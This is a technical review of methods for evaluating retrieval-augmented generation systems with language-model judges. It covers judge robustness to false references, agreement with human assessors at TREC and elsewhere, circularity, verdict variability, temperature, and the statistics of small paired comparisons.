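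On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly chosen false ones, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. Reasoning seems to help some models, since Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% and its reasoning version from 99.0% to 85.2%. When the false reference agreed with a judge's own mistaken belief, accuracy barely changed, so the judges could do the task when the reference didn't conflict with their beliefs.

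Random replacements can be absurd, such as someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper. They reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions by 49 points, while more plausible replacements reduced it by 22. With random replacements, explicit instructions to follow the reference reduced the drop to 34 points, but asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased it to 66.

A judge that overrides its documents is sometimes helpful. In an example from *Task Matters* (2025), the question was whether toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". A passage recommended treating it with motor oil, and a model told to answer from the passage repeated the advice. GPT-4o marked the model's answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. A single label of "correct" or "incorrect" can't show that an answer is both faithful to its source and unsafe to follow.

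Judges can also trust supplied information too much. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some tests they also saw a line from an incomplete register, which wrongly listed the old standard as still in force. These are the numbers of outdated citations they caught, out of 24:

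| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Adding information made every judge worse. A warning that the register might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the first three models, but also brought back false alarms about standards still in force.

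The two experiments probably differ in how much the judge learned about the subject in training, since training data covers basic science well but has little on the status of an obscure technical standard. Lee and colleagues likewise found smaller drops in accuracy on fast-changing facts, about which a model has weaker beliefs. A team can test its own judge by changing a few facts in the passages and checking whether the verdicts change with them.

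### One verdict or separate verdicts

A prompt in *JudgeBench* (2024) lists instruction following, groundedness, completeness and fluency, then asks for a single verdict of A, B or the same. It gives no rule for an answer that is more complete but less grounded. Suppose the judge prefers the new system on 60 of 100 questions and the baseline on 40. On 15 of those 60, the new system's answer contains an unsupported claim and the baseline's doesn't. On the other 85 questions, the answers are equally well supported. If faithfulness to the sources comes first, as in ContextualJudgeBench, the 15 wins become losses and the result changes from 60–40 to 45–55. Separate verdicts on support and usefulness would identify those 15 questions.

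Judging support and usefulness may also require different methods. Xu, Bansal and colleagues tested MiniCheck, a small model that only checks whether a text supports a claim. Scoring each answer separately, it identified the more faithful answer to questions 83.2% of the time and the more faithful summary 70.4%, compared with 84.4% and 59.2% for o1. The comparison favors MiniCheck because order can't affect separate scores, so guessing would get 50%. RAGAS, a toolkit that also scores answers separately, reached only 22.4% on questions. A reasonable design is therefore to check each answer's support separately against its passages, then compare usefulness side by side.

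Franzone and colleagues split the verdict into more parts for legal questions. One call to the judge recorded whether an answer attempted the question, and other calls rated its faithfulness to the passages, its correctness against a reference and its completeness. A fixed rule then determined the winner from these labels. When other judges supplied the labels, 91.7% of the original winners stayed the same and 1.2% reversed. But the labels were coarse, and 2,380 of the 3,600 comparisons ended in ties. A side-by-side verdict on usefulness could break some of those ties, provided the report also gives the support results.

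## Studies that compare judges with people

When researchers plant an error in an answer, they know which answer is right. Most questions put to a RAG system have no answer key, so researchers compare the judge's verdicts with those of human assessors. The agreement they report depends heavily on how they measure it and on how well the assessors agree with each other.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a judge and an expert each choose between a new system and a baseline on 100 questions:

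| | Expert prefers new system | Expert prefers baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers new system | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Judge prefers baseline | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 80 questions. But both choose the new system 85% of the time, so they would agree often even if the judge picked winners at random at that rate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

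where p_o is the share of questions on which the two agree and p_e is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. Here p_e = 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, so κ = 0.055 / 0.255 = 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If judge and expert had each split their choices evenly between the systems, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

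The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the judge, which chose the baseline on only 5 of the 15 questions where the expert preferred it. A judge that always chose the new system would agree with the expert on 85 questions, more than this judge does, but its kappa would be 0.

Agreement rates also depend on whether ties are included. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed with each other about 63% of the time with ties and 81% without them. GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time with ties and 85% without them. The rates are higher without ties partly because two equally likely verdicts match by chance half the time, while three match a third of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement between people is about 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without them.

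Scores on a scale allow still more measures. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six models with human raters at Bloomberg, which sells legal research tools. The task was to score how relevant a passage was to a legal query, from 1 to 4. These are the results for three of the models:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 2 70B | Prometheus 2 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
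| Cohen's kappa | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Gwet's AC2, linear weights | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Exact agreement and plain kappa count a 3 against a 4 as just as wrong as a 1 against a 4, while alpha and AC2 give partial credit when the scores are close. Rank correlations don't measure strictness, so a judge that always scored one point below the raters would have a perfect rank correlation and no exact agreement. Llama 2 rarely gave the same score as the raters but ranked the passages nearly as well as GPT-4o did. Prometheus 2 does better than Llama 2 on four of the seven measures and worse on three.

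Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 when most ratings fall into one category, because kappa and alpha can then be low despite frequent agreement. Their appendix misstates the formula's term for chance agreement, which in Gwet's definition shrinks as the ratings become more lopsided. For two categories without partial credit, the term is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of choices for the new system. In the example above it is 0.255, which gives an AC2 of 0.73, compared with a kappa of 0.22. But the judge that always chooses the new system would score even higher on AC2, at 0.83. AC2 is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge notices when the baseline is better. Readers can check this if a report includes the full table of verdicts.

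### Tests on the legal systems

Pradhan and colleagues then compared two legal RAG systems on 117 real queries. System A combined keyword search with an open model, and System B combined improved retrieval with GPT-4. GPT-4o judged each query ten times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. For each criterion, they ran a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the test used in the GraphRAG evaluation.

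They corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which multiplies the k-th smallest of m p-values by m/k. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, while Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm. If the third-smallest of six p-values is 0.02, Benjamini–Hochberg raises it to 0.04 and Holm to 0.08.

System B won on relevance (p = 0.036), completeness (p below 10⁻¹⁷) and correctness. System A won on readability and on avoiding claims from outside the sources (both p ≈ 0.02). These p-values describe GPT-4o's preferences, not necessarily people's. The published figures on agreement between judges and people cover the relevance of passages, not these qualities of answers, and GPT-4o is related to the model that wrote System B's answers. Arawjo found that even close agreement with people does not make significance tests on raw judge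 scores reliable.

### Single answers and whole systems

In the 100-question example, the judge and the expert disagree on 20 questions, 10 in each direction, so both give the new system a win rate of 85%. If 18 disagreements had gone one way and 2 the other, the judge and the expert would still agree on 80 questions, but their win rates would differ by 16 points. Agreement on single answers is therefore different from agreement on which system is better.

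Miyaji, Moulin and colleagues, in *Evaluating RAG-based QA Systems*, provide a small example from a Brazilian consulting company. Two RAG systems, one running on GPT-4o-mini and the other on Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 50 real questions in Portuguese. Company experts preferred the Gemini system 75% of the time. These are the results for two side-by-side judges:

| Judge | Win rate for the Gemini system | Agreement with experts |
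|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, a model trained to judge | 60% | 80% |
| General-purpose model shown a few examples | 73.3% | 60% |

The general-purpose model came closest to the experts' win rate but agreed with them less often. If nobody declared ties, chance agreement would be about 62%, so its kappa is slightly below zero and its individual verdicts had no visible connection to the experts'. When Prometheus 2 scored answers separately, it rated the systems 4.1 and 4.0 out of 5, while the experts gave them 3.5 and 4.5. Its exact agreement was 66.7%, with a kappa of 0.25.

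Several of these percentages can't come from 50 questions, so some comparisons probably used fewer. Only one expert assessed each item, so there is no estimate of how often two experts would have agreed.

With many systems, researchers usually compare the judge's ranking with the human one by Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

If there are no ties, the judge and people order (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs differently, so a tau of 0.80 means that they disagree on one pair in ten.

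### The TREC assessments

The largest human assessments of RAG answers come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. In TREC's 2024 RAG track, research groups submitted answers to queries from Bing's search logs, citing a source for each sentence where possible. NIST assessors examined 45 runs, where a run is one system's answers to all the queries.

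*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) evaluates the content of the answers. For each query, GPT-4o read relevant passages and listed short facts, called nuggets, that a good answer should contain. For a query about African rulers and the triangular slave trade, one nugget was "African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms". GPT-4o marked each nugget as vital or merely useful and then checked which ones each answer contained. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supports.

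On 36 queries, assessors edited nuggets drafted by the model and matched them to the answers by hand. The fully automatic ranking of systems had a tau of 0.887 with the assessors' ranking, which means that about 6% of system pairs were in the opposite order. On another 20 queries, assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch, and tau fell to 0.727, or about 14% of pairs. The smaller number of queries explains part of the drop, since tau was 0.826 on a 20-query subset of the first group. The model's draft may also have influenced the assessors who edited it.

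On single answers, tau was only 0.30 to 0.44, and *The Great Nugget Recall* concludes that the automatic method is inadequate for debugging individual answers. Assessors helped most by editing the nuggets. When GPT-4o matched answers to the edited nuggets, the average tau within a query rose from 0.49 to 0.66.

The 2025 track used longer, multi-part queries. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 20 runs on 22 queries, with people and GPT-4.1 matching answers to the same edited nuggets. GPT-4.1 scored every run higher than people did, by 0.03 to 0.16 (0.09 on average). In 2024, GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors, so the direction of the bias can differ from one year's judge to the next.

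The model's scores exceeded people's by different amounts for different runs, which changed the ranking. People gave one run 0.27 and another 0.21, while the model gave them 0.31 and 0.32. In all, the published scores from people and the model ordered 14 of the 190 pairs of runs differently. Upadhyay and colleagues consider automatic scoring reliable for comparing whole runs but expect deviations on individual queries.

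Citation support shows the same pattern. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and NIST assessors judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. They agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentences. The published totals imply a chance agreement of 34%, and so a kappa of only about 0.33. However, tau between their rankings of runs was above 0.79.

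GPT-4o found no support in 18% of cases, and the assessors found none in 35%. If full support counts as 1 and partial support as 0.5, the average is 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for the assessors. A team that reported GPT-4o's average as its rate of supported claims would overstate that rate by human standards, even if GPT-4o ranked the systems correctly. On other queries, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase may have come from assessors deferring to the label.

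### What human disagreement does to the ceiling

Assessors also make mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed. Among those labelled from scratch, the new person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. In one case, the assessor had chosen "no support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gives those ages. These percentages apply only to disputed cases and depend on one person's judgement, so they don't show that GPT-4o is better than the assessors overall.

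Such errors limit measured agreement. Suppose two experts each pick the better answer 85% of the time and err independently. A perfect judge would agree with each expert only 85% of the time, and the experts would agree with each other 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench. If three such experts voted on each question, a perfect judge would agree with the majority 94% of the time.

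However, a judge can exceed human agreement without being accurate, because sharing the experts' mistakes, such as a liking for confident prose, would also make it agree with them more often. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) adds that the ceiling applies to any source of labels. A system gets a lower score for finding relevant documents that the labeller, human or model, missed.

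### Changing the judge

An agreement figure is also specific to the judge and the set of questions used to measure it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and upgraded the judge. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of human-labelled answers.

Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two remained significant after Holm's correction. Both compared the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a reliable difference. No judge was best on every set. GLM-5.1, one of two additional reference models, led on LLMBar, while MiniMax M2.7 led on PandaLM, a set of general instructions.

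In one set, people had graded 200 answers to technical-support questions on three levels. The smallest Qwen3 matched the human grade 59.5% of the time and the largest 53.0%. Their 95% intervals overlap (53–66% and 46–60%), so the larger model may not be worse, but its size brought no visible benefit. GLM-5.1 matched the human grade most often, at 68.0% (61–74%).

People agreed with each other much less on technical support than on PandaLM, with kappas of 0.56 and 0.92 respectively. The best judges' kappas with people were 0.62 and 0.75, so the PandaLM judge had more room to improve despite its higher kappa. The 0.62 is higher than unweighted kappa could be with 68% agreement on three levels, so Yang, Hou and Yang must have given near misses partial credit or used a different selection of items.

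Published results on how often a judge agrees with people on general questions are weak evidence of how often it will agree with them on questions about technical manuals. A team with its own RAG system also needs to check each new version of the judge against the team's human labels, because changing the judge alone could change the win rate.

### Judges that resemble the systems they judge

A judge that agrees with people about existing systems can still misjudge new systems that work the way it does. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) called this problem circularity. If the same model both ranks documents and grades the ranking, the ranking could score close to perfect regardless of how people would rate it. Systems built on other principles, such as keyword search, might be at a disadvantage.

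UMBRELA is a tool that prompts a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. On the 2024 TREC data, the ranking of retrieval systems based on its grades had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking based on human assessors' grades. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) presented the results as validation for this type of evaluation. Clarke and Dietz object in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024) that weak systems, which any method can identify, inflate the overall figure. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors ordered about one pair of systems in four differently.

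Clarke's team had also submitted a run designed to exploit the automatic assessment. It pooled the results of 15 search methods and had GPT-4o grade and rank them. The run came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results:

| Systems compared | Tau, as submitted | Tau, after reordering |
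|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five systems, tau after reordering was −0.40, meaning that 7 of the 10 pairs were in the opposite order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. The reordering improved the systems according to the human grades, so using the judge as a component made sense, but UMBRELA could no longer be used to measure the improvement.

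The evidence is limited because it comes from 27 queries, has no error bars, and covers passages rather than whole answers. Two groups of people would probably also disagree more about systems of similar quality than about systems that vary widely, but Clarke and Dietz do not compare two groups of people.

Defenders of automatic assessment point to its record on real submissions. *A Large-Scale Study* notes that UMBRELA often finds passages more relevant than assessors do, but adds that people also differ in strictness and that better prompts might change the model's behaviour. In 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues again found close agreement between automatic and human assessment of whole runs. This record supports using the judge on systems like those already tested, but it doesn't cover systems that adopt the judge's own methods. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) accepts such judges only for systems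 that don't use them internally. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) proposes using the judge as a noisy signal for choosing which versions people should evaluate.

In a RAG comparison, the problem arises when the new system revises its drafts with the judge's model or prompt and the baseline doesn't. The judge's past agreement with people is then a poor guide to how well it will rate the new system's answers, so the team needs human labels for those answers. The risk is milder for ordinary upgrades. Two versions of one product are usually close in quality, so the figure for the top 20 systems is a better guide to them than the figure for all 75.

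The Auto-Judge project tests judges on new systems as they appear. According to TREC, each of its tracks had been choosing its own judge, with little evidence that the choices were optimal. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Judge*, collected answers from three TREC 2025 tracks and compared the judges' rankings of systems with the official ones. The organisers keep the official results secret, so that model developers can't train on them. The table gives tau for three simple judges:

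| Judge | DRAGUN (trustworthiness of news) | RAG track | RAGTIME (facts covered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula based on keywords and length | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

On DRAGUN, a formula that uses no language model ranked the systems better than either model did, although Qwen2.5 did better on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems. On the RAG track, Qwen2.5's tau was 0.51, so it ranked about a quarter of the pairs of systems in the opposite order from people. Farzi and colleagues offer these judges as baselines. Both models are older, so newer judges may do better.

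The highest figures, for RAGTIME, measure agreement with a language model rather than with people, because a model from the Llama family produced the official RAGTIME scores. Farzi and colleagues cite this to explain why Llama 3.1 did better than Qwen2.5 on RAGTIME but worse on the other two tracks.

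## Experiments that repeat the same judgement

A language model judge can disagree with people because its standards differ from theirs or because its verdict on the same answers varies between runs. Repeating the same prompt isolates the second cause. Verdicts can vary because a language model normally picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities it calculates. The temperature setting controls this randomness. At 1 the model uses those probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most probable word.

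Anand audited papers that use a judge to compare systems and found that only about one in five stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

### How often the verdict changes

For *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan collected just over 10,000 judgements from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each of the 29 tasks had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, chosen to be close in quality. In the main experiment, at temperature 1, each judge compared each pair of answers 50 times and also scored each answer separately 50 times. A task's flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. If a judge chooses A 40 times, B 7 times and a tie 3 times, the flip rate is 20%.

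| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Questions above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

Verdicts were fairly stable on most questions and close to random on a minority. Both judges were consistent on factual knowledge and much less consistent on coding.

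Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between trials, so some flips may come from position bias. The randomisation also casts doubt on the study's claim that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of questions. If the order is random, a judge that always prefers the same text will pick the first position about half the time, yet eight questions had no flips. The labels therefore probably refer to the answers rather than their positions in the prompt. In that case, the 72% reflects a preference for GPT-4o-mini's own answers.

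Other judges vary widely in how consistently they repeat a verdict. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same MT-Bench verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges at temperature 0 and found an average self-agreement of 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

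A judge model that agrees with itself is not necessarily accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave the same score again 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, but Llama's scores matched human ratings less well than Qwen's.

### What a majority vote corrects

Yagubyan estimates that if a judge compares the answers to 100 questions once each, about 14 of its verdicts will differ from the majority verdict it would give over 50 trials. Taking the majority of 11 trials per question reduces this to about 5. No person checked the verdicts, so a judge that chose the worse answer every time would show no errors on this measure.

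If every question had the average flip rate, a majority of three would reach 5 in 100. In the study, three votes left about 10 in 100, because most flips came from questions on which the judge's verdicts were nearly evenly split, where voting helps least. On two questions, GPT-4o-mini's majority was only 27 of 50 trials. Another 50 trials could easily reverse that result, so a verdict for either answer isn't meaningfully wrong. A majority vote would record a full win for the leading answer, while averaging would record roughly half a win for each.

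The 14 wrong verdicts also partly cancel out in the win rate, because they do not all favour the same system. If every minority verdict was for the other answer rather than a tie, GPT-4o-mini's flip rates imply that its randomness typically moves a win rate over 100 questions by about three points. That could reverse a gap of two or three points, but would seldom reverse a gap of ten points, the largest that Yagubyan considers at risk.

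Haldar and Hockenmaier checked majority votes against human labels. The judges had to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, a task close to checking a RAG answer against its passages. These are their accuracies in per cent, averaged over the two labels so that the commoner one does not dominate:

| Judge | One run | One run without random sampling | Majority of three |
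|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts accuracy, but the losses are no larger than the usual variation between runs. The gains from voting are clearer but small. If DeepSeek's errors had been independent across runs, three votes would have raised its accuracy to roughly 78%.

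A judge's errors across repeated votes are seldom independent, because it tends to misread the same answers in the same way. In a study of judge upgrades that kept the answers fixed, Yang and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes on LLMBar. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Voting can even make an error more likely on a particular question. If a judge prefers the worse answer in 80% of runs, a majority vote over 11 runs will choose it about 99% of the time.

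### The intraclass correlation

For scores, researchers often measure self-agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its simplest form,

ICC = V / (V + R),

where V is the variance between the answers' long-run scores and R is the variance between repeated scores for one answer. An ICC of 1 means that the judge always gives an answer the same score. If V is 3 and R is 1, the ICC is 0.75, and a quarter of the variance in single scores is the judge's randomness.

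Yagubyan reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so the judges' randomness accounts for 42% and 23% of the variance. A second calculation, which pools both judges, gives 44.7%. Pooling should give a figure between the other two, so the 44.7% must include something else. The second calculation compares variance between questions with variance within them, and the variance within questions probably includes real differences between the two answers or between the two judges.

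The ICC also depends on how much the answers vary. The answers in Yagubyan's study averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten, which left little variance for the judge to detect. If the judge's noise, R, stays at the study's estimate of 0.36, the ICC is 0.55 when V is 0.44 and 0.92 when V is 4.

Averaging k scores for each answer raises the ICC to

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC).

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 of GPT-5's solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.748 for a single score and 0.937 for the average of five, as expected from the Spearman–Brown formula.

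### Clear winners with nearly equal scores

Yagubyan found that GPT-4.1-mini, like GPT-4o-mini, often named a winner although the scores it gave the two answers separately hardly differed. Those scores differed by an average of 0.36 points out of ten per question, and neither model's answers scored significantly higher overall. Yagubyan argues that a forced choice creates apparent differences where none exist. However, the published prompts did allow a tie, and a tie was GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict on three questions.

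The scores don't establish that the answers were equally good, either. The significance test checks for a difference between the models' scores over all 29 questions, and the result may not be significant if each model was better on about half of them. On a single question, an average of 50 scores is fairly precise. With a typical variation of 0.6 points between repeated scores, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.6 × √(2/50) = 0.12, so a gap of 0.36 is three standard errors.

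One explanation for the clear winners is that comparing answers side by side reveals real differences that a coarse scale hides. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 60% of pairs tied. When it compared the same pairs side by side, 4% tied. The dataset's reference scores favoured one answer in 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores. GPT-5's side-by-side verdict matched the reference on 78.5% of these, from 66% where the reference gap was small to 94% where it was large.

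The other explanation is that side-by-side comparison makes trivial differences decisive. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested judges of recorded speech. One judge, UniSRM, gave clips nearly the same scores after a second of silence was added to each end, but it preferred the padded clip in only 6.9% of side-by-side comparisons. Other judges showed mixed effects or many ties.

Both explanations can apply to the same judge, because a format that makes it more sensitive to small differences does so whether or not those differences matter. Yagubyan's data can't distinguish between the explanations without human labels. A 60% win rate may therefore reflect large improvements or slight differences that the judge notices consistently. Average scores from rating each answer separately would give readers some idea of which it is.

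### Averaging repeats before testing

Averaging k verdicts on a question divides the judge's variance, R, by k and leaves the variance between questions, V, unchanged. With n independent questions, and without the bias term in the earlier error formula, this gives:

standard error = √((V + R/k) / n).

Suppose a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, so that an average of 0 means no advantage. With V = 0.20 and R = 0.10, the standard errors are:

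| Questions | Verdicts per question | Total judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.077 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.066 |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.063 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.055 |

Judging 100 questions once is more precise than judging 50 questions any number of times. Anand reached a similar conclusion for answers scored separately. For every total number of calls tested, the best design ran each judge once per question and used the remaining calls for more questions and more judges. With 120 calls on MT-Bench, for example, it used 30 questions and four judges. Repeats are more useful when a team can't get more questions or when the answers are close. Based on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in the Coin Flip study, five repeats would reduce the standard error by about a fifth.

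If an analyst treats five judgements on each of 50 questions as 250 independent observations, the standard error comes out as √(0.30/250) = 0.035, about half the correct 0.066. An average advantage of 0.10 then has a p-value of about 0.004 instead of about 0.13. If the two systems were equally good, this analysis would produce a significant difference about 31% of the time instead of 5%.

Verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, so the 250 verdicts contain as much information as 68 independent ones. As Miller explains, the solution is to average the repeats for each question and calculate the standard error from those averages. The same method applies to the five or six trials per question in the GraphRAG and BenchmarkQED evaluations. The analyst doesn't need to know V or R, because the spread of the 50 averages already reflects both.

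### What temperature zero fixes

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a verdict easier to reproduce, but it doesn't necessarily make the comparison more precise. Miller's example of true-or-false questions also applies to verdicts scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose the judge's probability of choosing the new system is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, V is 1/12 and R is 1/6. At temperature 0, the judge always gives its more probable verdict, so R falls to 0 but V rises to 1/4. With one verdict per question, the total is 1/4 at both temperatures. Averaging five verdicts per question at temperature 1 reduces the total to 0.117.

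The temperature can also change the win rate. If a system's probabilities of winning each comparison are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, its expected win rate is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0, because the judge then always picks the answer it favours, even if only slightly.

Even at temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on 7 of Yagubyan's 29 questions, and on one of them the flip rate was 50%. Yagubyan attributes this to small variations in how the provider's servers carry out the calculation, but random answer order could also have contributed if this test used it.

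Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove biases that recur on every run. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), a judge decided at temperature 0 whether two research hypotheses were the same. Repeating 180 judgements changed none of them, but reversing the order of the hypotheses changed 5. Changing the prompt can also change the verdict. When Yagubyan used a second prompt that asked for the same decision but told the judge to think step by step, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

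Perfect consistency may also come from the software between the researcher and the model. In Anand's first measurement, 99.8% of repeats were identical to the last character because the service was returning saved responses instead of running the judge again. Researchers need to switch off such caching before they measure self-agreement.

### Regenerating the answers

Repeating the judge keeps the answers fixed, but a RAG system may write a different answer the next time someone asks the same question. Let G be the variance between fresh pairs of answers to one question. With m fresh pairs per question and k verdicts on each pair, the standard error becomes

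√((V + G/m + R/(mk)) / n).

In the earlier example, each question had only one pair of answers, so the variance of 0.20 included G. Suppose 0.12 of it came from the questions and 0.08 from the answers. With 50 questions, judging five fresh pairs per question once each would give a standard error of 0.056. Judging one pair per question five times would give 0.066. Both designs use 250 judgements, but the first requires five times as many answers.

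*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected each system's answers three times and had a panel of judges grade each set three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between sets of answers as between gradings of the same set. On tests with right and wrong answers, Wang also found that regenerating answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. The amount of noise from regenerating answers depends on the model. On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues estimated G at 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B's scores and at zero for those of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A team can regenerate the answers to a few questions to see whether its own systems vary enough to justify regenerating the rest.

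Rerunning the judge or the systems on the same questions can't show how much the result depends on those questions. In the example with 50 questions judged once, the win-loss average would typically vary by √(0.10/50) = 0.045 between runs of the judge, while its full standard error is 0.077. A box plot of 25 such runs would show only the smaller variation. Wang gives an extreme case in which each of two models always repeats its own answer to a question. One gets 50 of 100 questions right and the other 52. Every rerun would reproduce the two-point lead, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

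## Statistical theory: effect size and significance in a small paired sample

A team can test only a sample of the questions users might ask, but it can use the variation in results across that sample to estimate how much the overall result would change with new questions. Standard significance tests nearly always agree when the sample has thousands of questions, but with only a few dozen, two textbook tests can disagree about whether the same result is significant.

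Suppose a judge compares a new RAG system with a baseline side by side on 40 questions. The new system wins 22, loses 10 and ties 8. Each question has one verdict, and the questions are independent, so no two share a document or template.

### Stating the size of the advantage

The new system won 55% of the questions, and counting each tie as half a win raises its win rate to (22 + 8/2) / 40 = 0.65. Readers can easily mistake the win rate for the share of questions won.

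The net advantage is the share of wins minus the share of losses, (22 − 10) / 40 = 0.30. The best estimate for 100 similar questions is 30 more wins than losses. The net advantage equals twice the win rate minus 1, so the two contain the same information, but the net advantage is harder to misread, and zero means no advantage.

The win-to-loss ratio is 22/10 = 2.2, so excluding ties, the judge picked the new system 2.2 times as often as the baseline. The ratio is unstable when there are few losses. If two of the ten losses had been wins, it would be 24/8 = 3.0.

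A standardised difference divides the average difference by its spread. With a win coded as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the 40 verdicts have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.85, so

d_z = 0.30 / 0.85 = 0.35.

The z in d_z shows that the effect size is calculated from differences within pairs, as Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* (2020) describes d_z as a signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio means little to someone choosing a product, but an analyst can use it to plan the next study. Because it has no units, it can be computed for both verdicts and ten-point scores.

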